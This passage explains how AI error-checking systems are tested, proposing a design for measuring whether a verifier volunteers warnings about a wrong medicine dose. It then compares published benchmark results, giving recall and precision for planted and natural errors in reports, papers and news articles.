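The rule also ignores false alarms on the other 99 claims. A stricter version gives credit only if the verifier flags claim 63 in the altered copy and flags nothing in the clean control. For a verifier with 90% recall, and assuming its mistakes are independent, the two rules give very different results:

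| False-alarm rate | Credit when only the dose claim counts | Credit when any flag in the clean control counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 0.5% |
| 0.23% | 90% | 71% |

The first rule measures whether the verifier can tell a right dose from a wrong one, and the second measures whether its reports have few enough false alarms to be usable. A tester should also publish recall and the false-alarm rate, because a low score for pairs doesn't show whether the verifier is missing errors or raising false alarms.

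### A proposed test of selective reporting

The tests above measure whether a system can find an error when asked to look. The patient asked about food, so a useful test must also measure whether the verifier volunteers a warning about dose and whether the patient notices it. The following design is a proposal, not a published test.

The tester starts with 100 briefings about different medicines, each in versions of 10, 30, 100 and 300 claims. Each longer version contains all the claims from the shorter ones, so the dose claim and the food advice are in all four. Every version has a clean copy and a copy with one dangerous error.

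To vary relevance, the tester changes the patient's question and leaves the text alone. The dose error is irrelevant to a patient who asks whether to take the medicine with food, but relevant to one who asks how many tablets they can take in a day. If the verifier reports the error only to the second patient, the text can't be the reason, because it is the same for both. Four lengths, two copies and two questions make 16 conditions and 1,600 runs.

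For each run, the tester records four things:

- **Detection:** whether the verifier's full record marks the planted error as contradicted.
- **Reporting:** whether the first message to the patient identifies the error.
- **True claims shown:** how many true claims the message lists or flags.
- **Noticing:** whether a reader of the briefing and the message can afterwards give the correct maximum dose.

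The invented results below are for the food question with 100-claim briefings, using one reader for each of the 100 altered copies.

| Verifier | Errors detected | Errors reported | True claims shown per message | Readers who give the right dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 1 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 1 | 40 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 99 | 35 |

A and B report the same number of errors, but A needs a different reporting rule and B needs better checking. C reports everything it finds, but its warning is hard to notice among 99 true claims.

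Detection is harder to measure if a verifier doesn't keep a record of its verdicts. The tester could ask it afterwards whether the maximum dose is correct, but the question might prompt a new check. A "no" would then show that the verifier can detect the error when asked, but not whether it had detected it before writing the message.

The design also needs some trivial errors, such as a wrong founding year. Otherwise, a verifier that reports every contradiction would do as well as one that weighs the possible harm. Planting a trivial error in an extra copy of each text, using only the food question, would add 400 runs. In these runs, the verifier should detect the error but leave it out of the first message or put it last.

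*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) provides a small precedent for testing readers. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with a tool that highlighted suspicious claims, and 30 minutes on another article without it. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the tool. But unlike a patient reading about food, the editors knew they were looking for errors.

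In the proposed test, readers should therefore get the patient's question and no hint that something may be wrong. Each person should read only one briefing, because someone who has seen one dose warning will probably look for another. Another group should read the altered briefing without a message from the verifier, since some readers may guess the dose or find it elsewhere in the text. The medicines should have invented names, and the tester should reveal the error at the end, so that nobody leaves with a dangerous belief about a real drug.

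### How many texts are enough

A result from a few texts can be far from the verifier's true recall. The usual 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where *p* is the share of errors detected and *n* is the number of texts. If a verifier detects 64% of the errors, the rate GPT-5 reached in Lovering and colleagues' test, 100 texts give a margin of about 9 points:

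1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 100) = 0.094

If a checker finds the planted error in 64 of 100 texts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 73%, a margin of about 9 points either way. With 400 texts, the margin would be about 5 points. If only 25 of the 100 texts contained dose errors, the margin for recall on those errors would be about 19 points.

Comparing two verifiers on the same texts is more efficient than testing each on its own set, because the tester can focus on the texts where their results differ. But a difference could still be due to chance. Suppose one verifier finds 70 of the 100 errors and the other 64, with eight found only by the first and two only by the second. If the verifiers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

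The formula doesn't work when the count is zero. Suppose a verifier raises no false alarms on 300 clean texts. If the true share of clean texts that trigger a false alarm were *r*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so 1% is a reasonable upper limit for *r*. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of texts.

That limit applies to whole texts. The 300 briefings contain 30,000 true claims, but these don't count as 30,000 separate tests, because claims in the same briefing share a leaflet and one misreading can cause many false alarms. Dividing 3 by 30,000 therefore doesn't show that the false-alarm rate per claim is below 0.01%. Zero false alarms is also hard to achieve on long texts. A verifier that wrongly flags only 0.23% of true claims would raise at least one false alarm in about 62 of the 300 briefings, if its mistakes were independent.

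Running the verifier several times on the same texts helps measure how much its answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing more texts. Ten runs on one briefing still cover only one medicine and one planted error.

These margins also affect what the verifier can tell the patient. If it catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the margin is about 6 points, so its true miss rate could plausibly be between 4% and 16%. It can then fairly tell the patient that its check misses about one error in ten, as long as the planted errors are about as hard to find as the ones in real briefings.

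## How often systems find errors in real documents

Published tests give very different estimates of how often AI systems find errors in documents, even for a single model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, found 64% of the inconsistencies that experts had planted in reports and books, and 39% of the errors that AI models had planted in research papers. It also found 48% of the mistakes that researchers had made in their own papers and later fixed. In a set of financial reports, the best model found only 11% of the mistakes that analysts had discovered.

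### Planted inconsistencies in long documents

The 64% comes from FIND, the test in which Lovering and colleagues had financial experts plant one inconsistency in each document. Each one took about two hours to create, annotate and review. In one example, a school district's table gives a total enrolment of 5,155, but the rows add up to 5,208. In another, the text refers the reader to a table about something else.

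The main test, by researchers at the AI company Kensho, has 375 documents, 75 of each type. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) adds results for a newer model, GPT-5.5.

| Documents | Average length in tokens | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment and economic reports | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
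| Companies' quarterly reports | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Local governments' bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| All | 63,000 | 64% | 76% |

Recall was generally lower on longer documents. For the two best models in the original study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell by about 2.6 points for every extra 10,000 tokens. Models also did worse on structural errors, such as a reference to the wrong table, than on wrong numbers. GPT-5 scored lower on documents about planned bond sales than on quarterly reports, but this could be due to chance, because there were only 75 documents of each type and the margins of error are roughly 6 to 11 points.

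The economic reports are the best comparison for the briefing because they are the shortest. If a designer puts the leaflet in the prompt with the briefing, the wrong dose becomes a conflict between two passages, and GPT-5.5's 92% suggests that a strong model would usually find it. That comparison is optimistic because FIND's prompt asks only for inconsistencies. Kensho has also released the dataset, so newer models may have seen some of it in training.

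### Flags that match no planted error

GPT-5 reported an average of 3.2 inconsistencies per document in FIND, but experts had planted only one in each. If every report that didn't match a planted inconsistency counted as a false alarm, its precision would be 20% (0.64 planted inconsistencies found per document ÷ 3.2 reported).

The experts examined a sample of those other reports and judged 52.5% to be real inconsistencies already in the documents. If that share holds for the whole test, GPT-5's precision was about 62%, three times the figure from the answer key alone. The experts considered another 14% helpful though not strictly inconsistencies, such as reports that pointed out an ambiguous sentence.

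Research papers had even more unplanted errors. Of the 196 findings in 50 papers mentioned earlier, the 136 real ones were all inconsistencies that the original authors had missed. In 25 of those papers, the authors had fixed a different inconsistency in a later version. Lovering and colleagues chose the other 25 without regard to whether they had a known inconsistency. In this second group, GPT-5 made an average of 4.4 suggestions per paper, of which only about 1.2 were wrong. A tester who used those papers as error-free controls would have counted all the suggestions as false alarms.

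The judgements are uncertain. Two of the researchers graded the suggestions for the research papers. They initially agreed on only 67.8% of them and settled the rest by discussion, with no independent way to check the outcome. None of the inconsistencies changed a paper's conclusions, so most of these findings are closer to minor errors, such as a wrong founding year, than to serious ones, such as a wrong dose.

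Lovering and colleagues also ran models on late drafts of their own paper. The models found five inconsistencies, but a person found an error they had missed, a table with its columns in the wrong order. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected that the text gave recall of up to 11% while a table in the appendix showed a maximum of 9%. It labeled the text as incorrect, but the table was out of date. A verifier that finds two conflicting doses in a briefing could also mark the correct one as wrong unless it has the leaflet.

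### Harder errors in research papers

GPT-5's recall was lower in FLAWS. Xi and colleagues made 713 altered versions of machine-learning papers for it, each with one planted error that undermines a main claim. A model could list up to ten suspicious passages per paper.

| Model | Found in first three passages | Found in up to ten | Typical number listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
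| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

The models' scores are much closer when only the first three passages each model lists are counted, so much of GPT-5's lead over Gemini comes from listing more passages, which also gives a person more to check. Nobody judged whether the other passages contained real mistakes, so FLAWS gives no precision figure.

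In Xi and colleagues' study, GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors it had written itself, although it had missed all of them when the errors were being filtered. The second time, the scoring was more lenient and GPT-5 read a PDF instead of the paper's source code, so some of the improvement may not be real. But the result suggests that a model that misses an error once may still be able to find it.

### What an F1 score hides

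*FinED-Bench*, the test of financial documents in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, reports its main results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On a small English set of 56 documents with 198 errors, GPT-5 had a precision of 57.3%, a recall of 50.0% and an F1 of 53.4%, the highest F1 of the nine models tested.

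F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but you can't tell from it which one is low. The verifier in the running example has 100% recall and 25% precision, so its F1 is 40%. A verifier with 25% recall and 100% precision would also score 40%, but it would miss three in four dangerous doses.

The main part of *FinED-Bench* has 973 Chinese financial documents with an average of 4.2 errors each. GPT-4o wrote the errors, which cover 15 types, such as impossible dates, wrong units and contradictory contract clauses, and five financial experts checked them. A detection counts only if the model quotes the right sentence and names the right type of error. GPT-4o had the highest F1 of the models tested, at 48.3%, while two finance students who checked a sample of 100 documents scored 63.6%.

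GPT-4o had higher recall than the students. For example, it found 57% of the errors that required financial reasoning, while the students found 44%. The students had a higher F1 because at least 83% of what they reported was right, compared with at most 43% for GPT-4o in any category. GPT-4o might still be more useful to a pharmacist who can quickly dismiss a false alarm.

Some of GPT-4o's apparent false alarms may also have been right. The researchers report 187 errors in 50 real financial documents. If the test documents had errors of their own, the answer key wouldn't list them.

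The evidence is limited for the earlier finding that errors in the middle of these documents are the hardest to find. Results by position cover nine models, which don't include GPT-5 or GPT-4o. Six of the nine did worst in the middle, two did worst at the beginning, and one found no errors in either the beginning or the middle.

### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on both. They did the study at Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper publisher, and began with 234 corrections to its articles. Most of the mistakes were a wrong word or number, so they wrote programs that made similar changes to other articles, such as replacing a person's name or adding an extra zero.

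GPT-5.4 found 38.8% of the wrong words and numbers in these altered articles, and 78.7% of the words and numbers it marked were wrong, for an F1 of 52.0%. On 147 of the real mistakes, its F1 was only 16.9%. The researchers suggest that finding real mistakes depends more on background knowledge that isn't in the article. For example, a reader would have to know a company's capital to notice that an article gives it as 30 million yen instead of 35 million.

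The paper doesn't report recall separately for the real mistakes, and GPT-5.4's F1 score of 16.9% is consistent with a wide range of recall values. Recall would be only 9% if everything the model marked was a real mistake, but it could be much higher if most of its marks were false alarms.

GPT-5.4 also had to work from memory, without a search tool or reference documents. A verifier with the right leaflet has a much easier task, so the 16.9% isn't a good estimate of how often it would catch a wrong dose.

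In the study, GPT-5.4 did relatively well on errors like the one in claim 63, where the unit is wrong or the number has too many or too few digits. This is probably because such errors often produce absurd results. Iwamoto and colleagues give the example of a record human body weight of 635 grams instead of 635 kilograms. A dose of 400 mg isn't absurd in itself, since many medicines come in that strength, so a model would still need to know something about this particular medicine.

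But LLMs may rarely make this kind of mistake. The researchers examined 620 wrong LLM answers from two older collections and found only one that had the wrong number of digits, the wrong unit or a type of spelling mistake specific to Japanese. In the larger collection, most wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. An AI-written briefing might therefore be more likely to give a maximum of 60 mg than 400 mg, and the smaller error would be less dangerous but harder to notice. However, the larger collection contained errors that researchers had deliberately got a model to produce, so it may not represent what models do in normal use.

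Lovering and colleagues found a similar drop in some published documents with known mistakes. In 25 papers whose authors had corrected a mistake, GPT-5 found it in 12 (48%, plus or minus about 20 points). In 45 financial reports, the best models found 7% to 11% of the mistakes that analysts had identified. These reports were shorter on average than the documents in the main test, so length probably isn't why the models missed so many. Most of the mistakes involved totals in long tables, and the evidence for each was spread over 19 places on average, compared with five in the main test.

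*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents *SPOT*, a benchmark of 83 research papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors acknowledged or that led to a retraction. No model exceeded a recall of 21.1% or a precision of 6.1%.

The 6.1% is probably too low, because papers can contain smaller errors that aren't in the answer key. The acknowledgement also may not list every result that the error affects. But a model can point to the right theorem and give an irrelevant reason, which a lenient judge could wrongly count as a hit. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* recommends having a second expert review what models report.

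Natural errors in test sets are also a selected sample. Those in SPOT and the Nikkei corrections got past the people who checked the text before publication, which may make them harder to find than average. But an answer key can include only errors that somebody eventually found, and the ones nobody has noticed may be harder still.

**Contradictions in Wikipedia.** *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. The researchers based this estimate on hand-checked results from their system, CLAIRE, which searches Wikipedia for statements that conflict with a given fact. CLAIRE also helped the eight editors described earlier find 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour.

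Probably fewer than 3.3% of the facts are false, because that figure also includes true facts contradicted by false ones. The estimate still matters for verifiers that use Wikipedia as evidence. If the briefing's sources were equally inconsistent, a verifier that flagged every claim contradicted by any page would raise about three false alarms per 100 claims, as many as in the running example.

The researchers also used CLAIRE to build WikiCollide, a test set of 955 facts, of which 34.7% are inconsistent with another statement. The set has enough errors to measure recall, but inconsistencies are about ten times as common in it as in Wikipedia, so precision measured on it would be far too optimistic for Wikipedia.

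### When experts get the answer key wrong

Tests on natural text need people to decide which claims are false, and experts can be surprisingly bad at this. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in long AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed six research questions in their own field, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

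The researchers hid claims with known answers among those the specialists were checking. Most were sentences from the reports that the researchers had made false, for example by reversing cause and effect or leaving out an important qualification. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

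Of the 143 hidden claims in the test set, 120 were altered, so labelling every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The specialists got 56 claims wrong. At most 23 of those were unaltered, so the specialists misjudged at least 33 of the altered claims, or at least 27% of the errors in their own fields.

Huang and colleagues responded by making the answer key open to revision:

1. The verifier under test gives a verdict on every claim.
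2. Where the verdict differs from the key, the verifier submits its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, either a human expert or an AI agent, compares this with the reasons already in the key and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
4. The researchers update the key and score the verifier against the new version.

The specialists went through three rounds of this, with a stronger AI agent each time. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. In the first round, the agent led them to correct 32 mistakes and to change only four correct answers to wrong ones. They also rejected the agent's wrong answer 19 times. The initial labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time, and the three rounds of revision took the rest.

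In this procedure, an auditor reviews a claim only if the verifier disagrees with the key, so a claim that both get wrong in the same way is not reviewed. In the first round, the specialist and the agent were both wrong about 16 of the 143 hidden claims, and none of those labels improved. Repeated updates could also bias the key towards the kind of evidence that AI agents tend to find. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck the key once more than 5% of its verdicts have changed.

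They also used their verifier to look for mistakes in other tests, including *Factcheck-Bench*, the source of the 80% recall and 52% precision quoted earlier for GPT-4 with Google search. The verifier initially agreed with 82.0% of the *Factcheck-Bench* labels. When people reexamined a sample of the disagreements, its estimated accuracy rose to 93.0%. This suggests that some of the original labels were wrong or ambiguous, but the correction could only raise the estimate, because nobody reexamined the cases where the verifier and the label agreed.

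With GPT-5, the verifier had an accuracy of 87.2% on Huang and colleagues' own test set, in which about 38% of the claims were unsupported. (They count undecided claims as unsupported.) It accepted 91.9% of the supported claims (recall), and 87.9% of the claims it accepted were supported (precision). These figures imply that it rejected about 80% of the unsupported claims, and that about 86% of the claims it rejected were unsupported. If only 1% of the claims were unsupported, about 9% of the claims the same verifier rejected would be unsupported.

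### Why the results can't be ranked

The table puts the main results together. The figures for *DeepFact* are the ones calculated above.

| Test | Origin of errors | Errors per document | What counts as a hit | Recall | Precision | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovering and colleagues, main test | Planted | 1, plus natural ones | A finding matches the planted error | 64% | About 62%, including natural errors | GPT-5, 2025 |
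| Kensho, same test | Planted | 1, plus natural ones | A finding matches the planted error | 76% | Not given | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
| Xi and colleagues | Planted | 1 | One of up to ten passages matches | 39.1% | Not given | GPT-5, 2025 |
| *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, English set | Planted | 3.5 | Right sentence and type of error | 50.0% | 57.3% | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Iwamoto and colleagues, altered articles | Planted | Usually 1 | The exact wrong word or number | 38.8% | 78.7% | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
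| Iwamoto and colleagues, real mistakes | Natural | At least 1 | The exact wrong word or number | Not given (F1 16.9%) | Not given (F1 16.9%) | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
| Lovering and colleagues, research papers | Natural | At least 1 | A finding matches the known mistake | 48% | 70% | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Lovering and colleagues, financial reports | Natural | At least 1 | A finding matches the known mistake | 7–11% | 51% for GPT-5 | Best models of 2025 |
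| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | Natural | 1.1 | A finding matches the acknowledged error | At most 21.1% | At most 6.1% | Models up to May 2025 |
| Huang and colleagues | Both | 38% of claims | The verdict matches the revised key | About 80% | About 86% | GPT-5, 2025 |

This table can't show whether Huang and colleagues' verifier finds errors better than the other systems, because it was tested differently. It received one claim at a time and could search the web at length, while GPT-5 in the main FIND test received an entire document and had to choose which parts to check. With GPT-4.1, the verifier cost about $1.16 per claim, or $116 for the briefing's 100 claims, although checking ten related claims together reduced the cost to about $0.21 each.

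The scoring rules differ too. Xi and colleagues accept any of ten passages, while *FinED-Bench* rejects a correctly quoted sentence if the model names the wrong error type. The gap between 6.1% and 70% precision on research papers is partly due to how false alarms were identified. The 6.1% comes from comparing reports with a list of known errors, and the 70% comes from people checking whether each report was right.

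Each test also has its own mix of difficult and easy errors. The filter in FLAWS removed most of the errors that GPT-5 wrote, and finding the natural mistakes in many of the financial reports required adding up long tables. A verifier for medicine briefings rarely needs the skills that these errors test. All of these tests also ask the model to check for errors, whereas the patient asked only about food.

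The table's only nearly like-for-like comparison is on FIND, where GPT-5 missed 36% of planted errors and GPT-5.5, the newest model in the table, missed 24%. CodeRabbit's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are more recent, but they are for errors in code.
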